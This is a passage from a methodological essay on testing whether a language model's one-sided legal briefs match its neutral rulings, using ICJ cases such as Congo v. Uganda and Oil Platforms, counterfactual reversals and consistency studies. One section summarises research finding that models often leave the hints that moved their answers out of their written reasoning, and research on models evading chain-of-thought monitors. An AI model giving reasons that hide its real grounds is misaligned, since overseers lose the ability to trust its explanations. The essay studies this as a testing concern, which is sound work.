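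Nicaragua went further and argued that by claiming collective self-defence, the United States had admitted everything Nicaragua accused it of. The judges agreed that a state that pleads self-defence without denying the conduct may well be admitting both that it acted and that the act would otherwise be wrongful. But the United States had never listed the measures it was defending, so by pleading self-defence it had acknowledged only that some of the activities were its own.

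This reasoning applies only partly to a model. Courts trust admissions because the speaker has something to lose, and a model loses nothing by conceding that A never asked B for help. Its concession does go against the instruction to argue for A, which is some evidence that the weakness is hard to ignore. But the model may concede a point just because briefs in its training data usually concede something.

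### What Uganda argued and left out

*Congo v. Uganda* shows several of these treatments in a real case. From 1997, Ugandan troops operated in eastern Congo with the government's permission, fighting rebels who raided Uganda from there. In August 1998 they captured the border towns of Beni, Bunia and Watsa. By 1 September they were at Kisangani, far from the border, and they kept advancing until July 1999.

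Uganda divided its defence by date. It claimed Congo's consent until 11 September 1998, self-defence from then until the Lusaka peace agreement of 10 July 1999, and consent again under that agreement. It acknowledged that only self-defence could justify its operations in the middle period.

For that period, Uganda pointed to attacks by the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), a rebel group based in Congo. The International Court of Justice accepted that five attacks had taken place between June and August 1998, including one on a technical school that killed 33 students. Uganda argued that Congo and Sudan were backing the rebels, but it never claimed that Congo's own army had attacked it.

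The Court examined the alleged backing in detail and found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the attacks, directly or indirectly. Much of Uganda's evidence was internal documents, often unsigned. An independent report suggested that the rebels were exploiting the Congolese army's inability to control the border, which is different from receiving its support. The Court also held that even if the attacks could be added together, they were not attributable to Congo.

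The Court noted that Uganda had never claimed an attack by Congo's own army and hadn't reported to the Security Council in August or early September 1998 that it was acting in self-defence. Uganda insisted that it was responding to past attacks, but it relied heavily on a document from its own High Command that set out five aims for the operation, and only one of them referred to something that had already happened. The others were about preventing future dangers. The Court rejected the self-defence claim "for all these reasons", without saying whether any one of them would have been enough.

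Uganda accepted, as part of its own case, that the rebels had carried out the attacks. It contested the legal consequence by arguing that Congo was behind the attacks, and it lost on the evidence. It couldn't have claimed an attack by Congo's army if there hadn't been one. A reader who sees only that Uganda "never claimed" such an attack could easily conclude, wrongly, that it avoided the question of who had attacked it.

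The capture of the three border towns in August is a better candidate. The International Court of Justice found that these operations went far beyond anything Congo had agreed to, so only self-defence could justify them. It observed that Uganda had never made that argument. Uganda may have feared that offering self-defence as a fallback would weaken its claim of consent, but the judgment gives no reason for the omission. Uganda's counsel can't be asked in a fresh context, so nobody can say whether this was avoidance, oversight or a deliberate choice. The omission didn't decide the claim, since the Court went on to consider self-defence for the whole period from August 1998.

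The Court did so partly because of what Ugandan officials had told the Porter Commission, a Ugandan inquiry that took evidence under oath. Uganda's lawyers said the country began acting in self-defence in September. But General Kazini, who commanded the Ugandan forces in Congo, had testified that the operation, code-named Safe Haven, began after the capture of Beni on 7 August. The Court gave weight to this kind of testimony because it went against Uganda's interest, and it treated August and the following months as one operation.

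One of Uganda's open concessions also hurt its case. Uganda said it had never denied helping Congolese rebel movements, and argued that the help stayed within the limits of self-defence. The judges found no proof that Uganda had created or controlled the rebel group MLC, but held that training and arming its fighters was still unlawful. Once its self-defence claim had failed, Uganda had no justification for the help it had admitted. According to the press release of the International Court of Justice (2005), the judges found by sixteen votes to one that Uganda had violated the ban on the use of force, partly because it had supported irregular forces.

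### What models leave out when they summarise for one side

The closest evidence on how a model's role affects what it includes comes from *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025). The study used 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. Two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, each summarised every judgment four times, once as a judge, once with no role, and once for each side. The sides were the prosecutor and defence attorney in criminal cases, and the attorneys for the plaintiff and respondent in private law. This produced 1,600 summaries.

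In a preliminary check, o1 wrote three summaries for each role and case. A third model, o3-mini, compared them with experts' summaries from a Swiss law blog and gave each a bias score from 0 to 10 based on the legal points it left out. The scores hardly varied between repeated summaries for the same role. Summaries for the judge role averaged about 6.5. The average was 0.15 higher for prosecutors and between 0.48 and 0.57 higher for the three kinds of attorney.

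These gaps are statistically clear but small. A score of 6.5 for an impartial judge suggests that the scale mostly measures differences from the blog. The instructions also told o3-mini which summary was neutral and which was tailored to a role, and this may have influenced its scores.

The main analysis had four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A model lists the relevant facts in the judgment and, separately, the legal reasoning.
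2. **Favourability.** A model labels each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one side, which is the defence in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private law.
3. **Inclusion.** A model checks whether each item appears in the summary, in any wording.
4. **Scoring.** The researchers calculate the share of items included, and subtract the share of unfavourable items included from the share of favourable ones.

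For example, a summary that includes 6 of 10 favourable facts and 5 of 10 unfavourable ones scores 60% − 50%, or 10 percentage points. A positive score means the selection leans towards the defence or the plaintiff.

Summaries written in the role of an attorney generally included fewer facts than those written in the role of a judge or with no role. The researchers found no consistent pattern for legal reasoning. The favourability scores below are in percentage points, with one column for each evaluating model, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

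| Role | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Criminal law* | | | | |
| Defence attorney | 1.2 | 4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Judge | 2.6 | 3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| No role | 4.7 | 4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| *Private law* | | | | |
| Plaintiff's attorney | 2.2 | −1.9 | −3.5 | −4.9 |
| Respondent's attorney | 0.6 | −4.4 | −4.1 | −2.5 |
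| Judge | 2.1 | 1.3 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| No role | 3.2 | −4.0 | −11.0 | −9.4 |

The differences between roles were small and varied with the evaluator. GPT-4o rated the plaintiff's attorney's selection of facts as leaning slightly towards the plaintiff, while DeepSeek rated it as leaning slightly the other way. In criminal cases, both rated the selection of facts as more favourable to the defence in summaries written with no role than in those written as the defence attorney. Legal reasoning in criminal cases fit the expected pattern best, because both evaluators scored defence attorneys as the most favourable to the defence and prosecutors as the least.

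The instructions also called for partisanship. They told attorneys to summarise the arguments that would help their client and the supporting facts, then to anticipate and refute the other side's case. Cho and colleagues report selective summaries "even when prompts include balancing instructions", but telling an attorney to refute counterarguments isn't really a request for balance. The study shows that models follow such instructions, but it can't show that they would favour one side without being asked to.

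Three people with Swiss legal training also rated the summaries of ten of the cases. They too found that attorneys included fewer facts. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.61 for the inclusion of facts and 0.57 for reasoning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 95% confidence intervals ran from below zero to about 0.9, so ten cases were too few to show whether the true agreement was poor or excellent. Agreement beyond chance on whether a summary favoured the defence or the plaintiff was 0.47 in criminal cases and 0.28 in private law.

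The raters found a much stronger lean than the automated scores showed. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. The difference is probably because the inclusion step checks only whether a fact appears. A defence attorney who mentions a damaging fact to refute it gets the same score as a judge who relies on it. A test of advocacy therefore has to record both whether the advocate mentions each weakness and how they treat it.

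### A coding scheme for two readers

The first step of the Swiss method also needs changing. Cho and colleagues took their facts from finished judgments, which contain only what the court accepted. In a dispute over armed force, the tester has to draw up the issue list from the case file before the model argues or rules.

Each weakness on the list has two parts, a fact and its legal consequence. For example, "A did not ask B to act" is the fact, and "so force may not have been necessary" is the consequence. Two readers then code every weakness separately, without seeing each other's answers, the model's ruling or its lists of weaknesses. They take these questions in order and stop at the first that settles the code:

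1. Does the advocate say what the weakness is, clearly enough for someone who hasn't seen the file? If not, the code is **omitted**.
2. Does the advocate accept that the fact counts against the state? If so, it is an **outright concession**, even if the advocate adds that other points outweigh it.
3. Does the advocate argue that the state would win even if the weakness were real? If so, it is a **concession for the sake of argument**, even if the advocate also disputes the weakness.
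4. Does the advocate deny the fact or its legal consequence? If so, it is **contesting**.
5. If none of these applies, the code is **bare mention**. This covers a brief that records in its account of the facts that A never contacted B, and then makes no argument about it.

For every code except "omitted", the reader copies out the sentence that justifies it. If the advocate contradicts the file, for instance by claiming that A did ask B, the reader also marks a misstatement. After both readers finish, the tester checks the omitted weaknesses against the lists from the fresh contexts and classifies each one as avoidance, oversight or unresolved.

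The tester should report how often the readers agreed before they discussed their differences. Raw agreement is misleading if one code is very common, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of weaknesses on which the readers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader used each code. If they agree on 32 of 40 weaknesses (80%) and would agree on 35% by chance, kappa is 0.45 / 0.65, or about 0.69. The Swiss raters had to judge whether a whole summary favoured one side. Readers should agree more easily about a single weakness, but only a trial with real readers can confirm that.

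Readers are likely to disagree about how to classify this invented passage by A's advocate: "No single raid by the militia was grave. But the raids killed 60 people within a year, and together they were an armed attack." The weakness is that there may have been no armed attack, because no single raid was grave. One reader might classify the passage as conceding because of its first sentence, and another as contesting because of its second. Under the scheme it is contesting, because the advocate accepts that no single raid was grave but denies that this rules out an armed attack. The advocate does not mention that the International Court of Justice has never found that a series of small attacks met the threshold. The issue list should have a separate entry for that weakness.

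The second passage reads, "Whatever contact took place between the two governments, B had made clear for years that it would not act." The code is "omitted", because someone who hasn't seen the file wouldn't learn that a missing request was a problem. If the model names the missing request in nine of its ten lists, the omission is avoidance. A reader might instead code the passage as a concession for the sake of argument, because "whatever" sounds like "even if". It would be one if the advocate had written "Whether or not A should have asked B to act first, B would have refused", which makes the weakness clear to any reader.

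## Which points decide a ruling

Suppose the model, now acting as the tribunal, rules against State A and explains that A never asked State B to deal with the militia. The missing request is the stated ground of the ruling and may also have caused it, but the explanation alone can't establish that. The model might have ruled against A because the strike killed many people, and then given the missing request as the more respectable reason.

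If the request did not affect the ruling, comparing it with the brief only compares two pieces of writing. The test therefore looks for decisive points, which are points that would change the ruling if they were reversed and the rest of the case stayed the same. A tester can ask a model to decide an old case again with one fact changed, as often as needed, which nobody can ask the International Court of Justice to do.

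### Reversing one point at a time

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the question that the tribunal must answer, such as "Was A's strike lawful self-defence?", and put the original file to the model 20 times, each time in a fresh context.
2. Write a second version of the file that reverses one point on the issue list and leaves everything else as it was.
3. Put the second version to the model 20 times in the same way.
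4. Compare how often the model ruled against A.

The effect of a point is the difference between the two shares:

effect = share against A (original file) − share against A (point reversed)

Suppose the model rules against A in 18 of 20 runs on the original file, and in 5 of 20 when the file instead says that A asked B for help. The effect is 90% − 25%, or 65 percentage points, so the missing request is decisive. If the second figure were 17 of 20, the effect would be 5 points, which could easily be chance, because models sometimes change their verdict on an identical file.

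The tester can start by changing the grounds the model states for its rulings. In Fluri and colleagues' experiment on human rights cases, rewording the most influential fact changed far more decisions than rewording a random one. The tester should also change a detail with no legal relevance, such as the name of the camp. If that changes the rulings as much as the missing request did, the model is reacting to something other than the law.

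Writing a reversal that changes only one fact is harder than running it. "A asked B to act, and B refused" adds the missing request but makes B look like the militia's accomplice. "A asked B to act, and B replied that it had no troops to send" avoids that but suggests that B was unable to stop the militia. A tester can write both versions, and if the ruling changes under both, the request itself is the more likely explanation.

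To test a point of law, the tester can add a sentence to the legal texts in the file, such as one saying both states accept that a series of small attacks can amount to an armed attack. The model may still apply the rule it learned in training, so it should state which rule it used. Otherwise, an unchanged ruling could mean either that the point didn't matter or that the model didn't apply the new rule.

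### When more than one ground is enough

Lawyers call reversing one point at a time a "but for" test, because it checks whether A would have lost but for that point. The test fails when A had two separate reasons to lose. Suppose A never asked B to act, and the militia's attacks also can't be attributed to B. In the table below, the middle column shows a tribunal that rules against A on either ground alone, and the right-hand column shows one that rules against A only when both are present.

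| Version of the file | Either ground is enough | Both grounds are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Against A | Against A |
| A asked B to act | Against A | For A |
| Attacks attributable to B | Against A | For A |
| Both changes | For A | For A |

In the middle column, reversing either point alone doesn't change the ruling. Under the "but for" test, neither point would count as a reason A lost, even though each was enough for A to lose.

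Accident law has the same problem. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have destroyed it alone, neither fire passes the "but for" test. The American legal scholar Richard Wright addressed this in the 1980s with the NESS test, which he developed from earlier work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set.

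Applied to rulings, it works as follows. Take a set S of weaknesses from the issue list. Leave the weaknesses in S as they are and reverse all the others in A's favour. Let v(S) = 1 if the model still rules against A, in at least 15 of 20 runs, say, and v(S) = 0 if it doesn't. S is a minimal sufficient set if

v(S) = 1, and v(S without i) = 0 for every weakness i in S

The weaknesses in S are together enough to defeat A, but would not be if any one were removed. In the middle column of the table, the missing request forms one such set and the lack of attribution forms another. In the right-hand column, both belong to the same set. A weakness counts as decisive if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, because reversing it would change the ruling if the other sufficient grounds were removed.

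This assumes that removing a weakness from A's case never hurts A. If the model rules for A on one file but against A on a version with one fewer weakness, it has broken this rule, and the tester has found an error before considering the grounds for the rulings.

Testing every combination soon takes too many runs. Five weaknesses give 2⁵ = 32 versions of the file, or 640 rulings at 20 runs each, and ten give 1,024 versions. A smaller design reverses each weakness alone, then starts from a file with every weakness reversed and restores each one alone. With five weaknesses that takes 12 versions, including the two starting files. These versions show which weaknesses are necessary to the ruling in the original case and which are sufficient alone. If no weakness is either, the tester has to test pairs.

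### The route to the result in *Oil Platforms*

In the *Case Concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ gave several grounds for one conclusion and wrote at length about an issue that did not decide the claim.

American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms twice. On 19 October 1987 they attacked the Reshadat complex, three days after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. On 18 April 1988 they attacked the Salman and Nasr complexes in response to the mining of the warship *Samuel B. Roberts* four days earlier.

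Under the 1955 treaty of amity, Iran had to win on two issues. It had to show that the attacks infringed freedom of commerce between the territories of the two countries. It would still lose if the United States could rely on a clause allowing measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". The judges took this defence first and read it in the light of the law on force. Their findings were as follows:

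| Point | October 1987 | April 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to Iran | Not proved | Not proved |
| Grave enough to be an armed attack | No, even if Iran was responsible | Left open |
| Necessity | Not met | Not met |
| Proportionality | Might have been met | Not met |

The evidence that Iran fired the missile in October 1987 included unclear satellite images and the testimony of a Kuwaiti officer, given ten years later. The ICJ found the evidence insufficient. Even assuming that Iran was responsible for the missile and the other incidents on the American list, it found no armed attack. It also found the American response unnecessary. The United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, and had hit one of them only as a "target of opportunity".

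Each of these three findings seems enough on its own to defeat the claim of self-defence. If American investigators had recovered missile fragments and traced them to an Iranian launcher, the finding on attribution would probably have changed, but the result would not. For the claim to succeed, all three findings would have to change, and even that might not be enough, because the judges said only that the attack might then have been proportionate.

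The reasons for the ruling on April 1988 are harder to separate. The judges accepted that mining a single warship might be an armed attack, but they rejected the American claim "in view of all the circumstances", including the doubt about who had laid the mine. Attribution was therefore one of several reasons, and the judgment doesn't list the others. The same doubt appears in the passage on proportionality, which describes the mining as the work of "an unidentified agency". If the file proved that Iran had laid the mine, the finding on proportionality might change too. The reversal procedure therefore keeps the rest of the file unchanged but lets the tribunal reconsider all its other findings.

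The judges spent 36 paragraphs explaining why the American defence failed, but they rejected Iran's claim because the American attacks had not interrupted commerce between the two countries. Earlier Iraqi attacks had already put the Reshadat platforms out of action, so there was no current trade there to interrupt. By April 1988 an American embargo had stopped direct imports of Iranian crude. Some Iranian oil still reached the United States after being refined in Western Europe, but the ICJ did not count that as commerce between the two countries.

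Under the reversal test, the embargo was decisive for Iran's claim, although it had nothing to do with whether the force was lawful. Iran would still have lost if the Americans had acted in lawful self-defence. Without the embargo, Iran would probably have won at least on the Nasr complex, which was working normally until the attack. A tester who asks a model "Who wins?" will therefore find different decisive points in the same file than one who asks "Was this lawful self-defence?"

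#### The judges who disputed the route

Several judges objected to the order in which the Court addressed the issues. *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) argued that a court need not examine a defence until it has found a breach, and pointed out that the United States had itself described either issue as enough to end the case. *Separate Opinion of Judge Owada* (2003) also held that the Court should have addressed the commerce clause first.

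*Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* (2003) accepts that the Court could choose the order in which it addressed the issues. It objects to the formal decision at the end, which opens by rejecting the American defence before dismissing Iran's claim, and so gave the impression that the first finding was essential to the second. Kooijmans checked the formal decisions in all earlier disputes between states before the Court and its predecessor, and found none that began with a finding that wasn't needed to decide the claim.

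The majority relied on its freedom to choose the ground for its judgment. It added that the original dispute was about force and that both states thought the issue important. Some judges voted with that in mind. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003), Judge Simma disagreed with the ruling on commerce but still voted for the paragraph containing it because he welcomed a statement on the legal limits of force. The paragraph passed by fourteen votes to two.

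Courts sometimes discuss a point at length to settle the law, and a model trained on their judgments may do the same. Neither the length of a discussion nor its place in the ruling shows that the point was decisive.

Higgins also criticized the Court for requiring the United States to prove an armed attack without saying how strong the proof had to be. If a test file also omits the standard of proof, a tester who adds evidence of attribution and sees no change in the ruling can't tell whether attribution was irrelevant or the new evidence was too weak. The file should state the standard, and the evidence in the reversed version should clearly meet it.

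### Whether a model's stated reasons match what moves it

Reversals take many runs, so it would be easier to rely on the model's written reasons. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports what produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint that had prompted the switch.

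Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They repeated earlier experiments of this kind, but made the task hard enough that the models had to work through several steps in writing, and those steps revealed what the models were doing. They distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that justifies an answer afterwards, and accept that the second kind is a problem for people checking a model for bias.

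The two results are compatible, because a model can follow a professor's hint without written steps but needs them for a long calculation. A ruling on force probably involves both kinds of process. The model has to work out how the scale of an attack compares with the scale of the response, so its written reasons may well show how it did so. It can lean towards a familiar ally, or against the state with the higher death toll, without any written steps, so its reasons may not show that. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so this distinction is more useful than the percentages.

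A tester can check a model's stated reason by changing the facts of the case. Suppose the model says that A lost because its strike was unnecessary, but still rules against A when the strike is made necessary. Either the stated reason was not the real one, or another ground was also enough. The tester can then restore the original facts on necessity and reverse every other weakness in A's case. If the model still rules against A, the lack of necessity was enough on its own, and the stated reason is supported. If the model rules for A, the lack of necessity was neither required for the original ruling nor enough to produce it, so the explanation was at best incomplete.

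The same method works for "even if" reasoning. Suppose a model writes that A would have lost even if B had been responsible for the militia. The tester can change the case so that B is responsible and see whether A still loses, whereas a reader of a human court's ruling has to take such a claim on trust.

### Two experiments that changed the case

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They repeated an earlier experiment on 31 American federal judges, varying how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Two versions of each factor gave four versions of the case, as in the table of State A's two weaknesses above, so the design can also show whether one factor matters only in combination with the other.

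Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The opposite was true of the human judges in the original experiment, run by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. Spamann and Klöhn reported in 2016 that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's personal characteristics, although those characteristics had affected the outcome. Human judges, like AI models, can therefore give reasons that differ from the actual grounds for their decisions.

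A Washington Post article, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges' response might show either their fallibility or their superior wisdom. A reversal experiment can't settle which, because it identifies only what changed a decision, and a lawyer still has to judge whether it should have. The result also comes from one older model and one case, in which a precedent clearly favored one outcome. Files on armed force often contain no such precedent.

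The second experiment is much larger. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) compared simulated jurors' verdicts on 500 invented American criminal cases, with and without a statement by the defendant. A language model wrote the cases and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models each played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views. The cases were close enough that only three produced the same verdict from every juror and model in every version.

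Wu scored each verdict for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15. Adding the statement left severity unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. The table gives results for four of the twenty models. A positive average means the statement made verdicts more lenient.

| Model | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged | Average reduction in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | 0.55 |
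| GPT-5.4 Mini | 11.6% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% | −0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% | −0.59 |

Fifteen of the twenty models became harsher on average. A tester should also count changes in each direction, because they can cancel out in the average. GPT-5.4 Mini's average hardly moved, yet more than a fifth of its verdicts changed in severity. Some of these changes must be random, and the main results don't compare them with how often verdicts would change if the same jurors decided the same file twice.

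A single statement could also offer a legal justification, express remorse, dispute the evidence and reveal something about the speaker. In one case, a woman accused of concealing a murder weapon explained that she feared retaliation against her family, which was a possible defence, and a Gemini juror who had found her guilty then acquitted her. In other cases, jurors treated an expression of regret as an admission of guilt. Removing the whole statement shows that something in it mattered, but a tester has to remove its parts separately to find out which ones did.

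To separate these influences, Wu fitted a statistical model with three factors: the statement's emotional force, the remorse it expressed, and how well the defendant's background suited the juror's political leaning. The match in background was the most consistent influence, and for most AI models a better match went with a more lenient response to the statement. But Wu had told the AI models to play jurors with particular opinions, so this doesn't show that a model told to rule neutrally would favour people or states in the same way.

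The jurors' explanations can't show how often stated reasons and verdicts disagree, because the model checked each verdict against its reasons and decided again if they didn't fit. This makes the data tidier for a study of persuasion, but it removes the mismatches that a test of decisive points must detect. A tester comparing briefs with rulings should keep the first ruling, even when its stated reasons support the opposite one.

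## When advocacy and ruling should agree

A tester who has coded a model's brief and worked out which points decide its ruling can compare the two. It isn't obvious that they should match, because the model wrote them in response to different requests. The argument for expecting a match has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable advocate recognises the weaknesses in its own side's case.
2. The weaknesses it concedes or avoids are the ones it recognises as serious.
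3. When the same model rules neutrally, it draws on the same assessment of the case.
4. So if the weaknesses it conceded or avoided don't decide its ruling, its assessment of the case is unstable.

The argument above works only if its premises are true. Suppose a model arguing for State A insists that A had no duty to ask State B for help, and later rules against A because A never asked. Under that argument, this is a mismatch because the model contested the decisive weakness instead of conceding or avoiding it, but many good lawyers would also have contested it.

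### Agreeing with one's own answer

In the nearest established test, researchers ask a model a question and then ask it whether its answer is right. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) called agreement between the two responses generator-validator consistency. In their example, from September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

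A model that approved every answer would always pass this test. Li and colleagues prevented that by sometimes asking for a wrong answer, or by making the model choose between two options in random order. Let r be 1 if they asked for a correct answer and −1 if they asked for a wrong one. Let v be 1 if the model later calls the answer correct and −1 if it doesn't. The model is consistent on that item when r = v, and guessing gives a score of about 50%.

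GPT-4's consistency averaged 75.8% over five tasks, and GPT-3.5's averaged 79.1%. GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of trivia questions but on 62.0% of arithmetic puzzles that required planning. Newer models have replaced both, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

One of the tasks resembles assigned advocacy. The model writes as a given persona, such as a supporter of gun control, on a topic the persona would oppose, such as the benefits of the right to bear arms. It then picks which of two personas is more likely to have written the text. GPT-4 was consistent only 52.0% of the time. Results for the open model Alpaca-30B suggest that such inconsistency comes from failing to write as the assigned persona, rather than from failing to recognise its own advocacy. Alpaca scored 82% at judging the personas but only 42% at writing as the assigned one, so it often hadn't argued the assigned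 side at all. A tester should therefore confirm that a brief argues for State A before comparing it with a ruling.

Li and colleagues tested only answers that the model had actually given. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard that covers every candidate answer, including those the model would rarely give. They measure the correlation between how likely the model is to produce each answer and how likely it is to approve it. For example, a model may complete "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit" more readily than with any other word, yet say no when asked whether olives are fruit.

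For the small model Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 when the task was to name the category something belongs to, and 0.58 for synonyms. For trivia questions, where the data contained only correct answers, it was 0.19. Training the tested models to rank answers in the same order both ways raised the correlation by about 0.32 on average. On trivia, Gemma's correlation rose to 0.57, but a score for how highly it ranked the correct answers fell from 52.8 to 9.6.

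A model may also leave a good answer unsaid just because people rarely say it. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of a request to name a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, but hardly anyone says oganesson. They correct for this by subtracting how readily the model gives the same answer when asked for a wrong one:

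adjusted score = log p(answer, asked for a correct one) − log p(answer, asked for an incorrect one)

Omissions from a brief need a similar correction. A model arguing for A may fail to mention the missing request because briefs seldom discuss such requests, rather than because the point hurts A. The tester can check by having the model argue for B. If it mentions the missing request only when arguing for B, the omission depends on which side it is arguing and can't be explained by how seldom briefs discuss such requests.

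In all three studies, researchers ask a model about its own answer to the same question. This assumes, as Rodriguez and colleagues state in the 2026 paper, that a consistent speaker asked for a correct answer never gives one it believes to be wrong. An advocate isn't bound by this. A model told to argue for A can write that A's strike was lawful, then rule that it was unlawful, without contradicting itself. The test therefore has to compare how the model treated particular weaknesses with the grounds on which it ruled, rather than compare the conclusions of the brief and the ruling. That comparison depends on the three premises.

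### Whether the model recognises its side's weaknesses

Debating models tend to be too sure of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 policy debates, and each model privately stated its chance of winning after every speech. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote before seeing their opponents' arguments, to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves and the researchers told them their chance was exactly 50%, the average still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

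This is only indirect evidence against the premise, because a debater can know every weakness in its own case and still expect to win if it thinks the other side's case is worse. Human college debaters in an earlier study put their chances of winning at 65% on average, which doesn't show that they couldn't see the weaknesses in their own arguments.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce something with a specified property and then judge whether it had that property. They corrected the agreement scores for chance, so that 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' judgments matched what they had produced fairly well (0.66) when they wrote a correct answer with sound reasoning, but no better than guessing (−0.08) when they wrote a correct answer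 with deliberately incomplete reasoning.

A model that leaves a gap in a brief may therefore fail to detect it on rereading, which is a good reason not to show the model its own brief and ask what is missing. The lists of weaknesses described earlier avoid this problem because the model writes them from the case file in a fresh context.

Even so, a model may fail to list a weakness that it would handle correctly if someone pointed it out. *UQ*, a 2025 study of very hard questions, found that as models improve, their ability to check answers grows faster than their ability to produce them. If the same is true in law, a strong model writing a brief might not think of whether A had to ask B first, even if it would decide that question correctly when the tribunal's instructions raised it. The tribunal's instructions should therefore leave out the issue list, so that the ruling doesn't get help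 that the brief didn't have.

The tester doesn't have to assume that this premise is true, because the lists check it for each weakness.

### Whether a brief reveals which weaknesses are serious

This premise is the easiest to attack, because advocates tend to contest the points that could lose them the case. Uganda did this when it argued that Congo was behind the rebels' attacks. A test that checks only what an advocate concedes or avoids will miss weak points that the advocate contests.

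When a model arguing for a state contests a weakness in the state's case, it has identified that weakness. If the same weakness later decides the model's neutral ruling, this is not a sign of instability, so the tester should report it separately and not count it as a failure. A decisive weakness that the model overlooked in its argument is more worrying.

Advocates also concede points that seem harmless, but such a concession is still evidence of how the model assessed the case. If the model conceded the missing request because it considered the point harmless, and then ruled against A on that ground, it gave the same point very different weight in the two roles. However, an advocate may also concede a fatal point because denying it would be absurd, so a concession alone does not show whether a weakness is trivial or overwhelming.

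Some concessions may be habits of style. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares human and model-written essays on debates from the *New York Times*. Models followed a paragraph of concession directly with a proposal 28.5% of the time, compared with 14.6% for human writers. Humans more often returned to supporting their own position. So a model might concede that A should have consulted B mainly to lead into a recommendation about future consultation. The version of the file in which A did consult B helps detect this, because a concession that appears in both versions doesn't depend on the facts.

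Debate experiments sometimes order an advocate to concede nothing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tells each debater that it may not "concede or abandon your assigned statement" and that winning is the primary objective. Read strictly, this lets a debater admit a weak point as long as it doesn't give up its whole position, but a model may well read it more broadly. The number of concessions would then reflect the instructions rather than the case. A tester can avoid this by telling the advocate that it may concede individual points where this makes the argument stronger. If the instructions can't be changed, the tester can still check which weaknesses the model contested and which it left out.

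When a model concedes a point against its instructions, the concession may be more informative, because it suggests the position was hard to defend. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had models argue for assigned answers to questions of physics, probability, logic and fact, and observed that some wrong answers were hard to defend coherently.

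But models can defend wrong answers convincingly. When participants got no feedback on whether their answers were right, a consistently wrong model still persuaded them 48% of the time. So a confident brief that concedes nothing is weak evidence that the case has no serious weakness. These questions had right answers, so defending a false position could lead to plain contradictions, but in a dispute over armed force, a model can usually find a respectable argument for either state.

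Avoidance is harder to attribute to a lack of space. In Cho and colleagues' study of Swiss judgments, the summaries that models wrote as an attorney were longer than those they wrote as a judge but generally included fewer facts. In the same criminal cases, OpenAI's o1 averaged 670 words as a defence attorney and 380 as a judge. The attorney summaries had room for the missing facts, though the facts left out were not consistently the unfavourable ones.

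### Whether the ruling draws on the same assessment

There is some evidence that a model's neutral view affects its advocacy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) established four models' views by asking them 300 moral and opinion questions five times each, then again in different words. The researchers then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's view and let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge seemed to favour. Yet they were more persuasive when they argued for their own earlier view, so they had not replaced it with the judge's.

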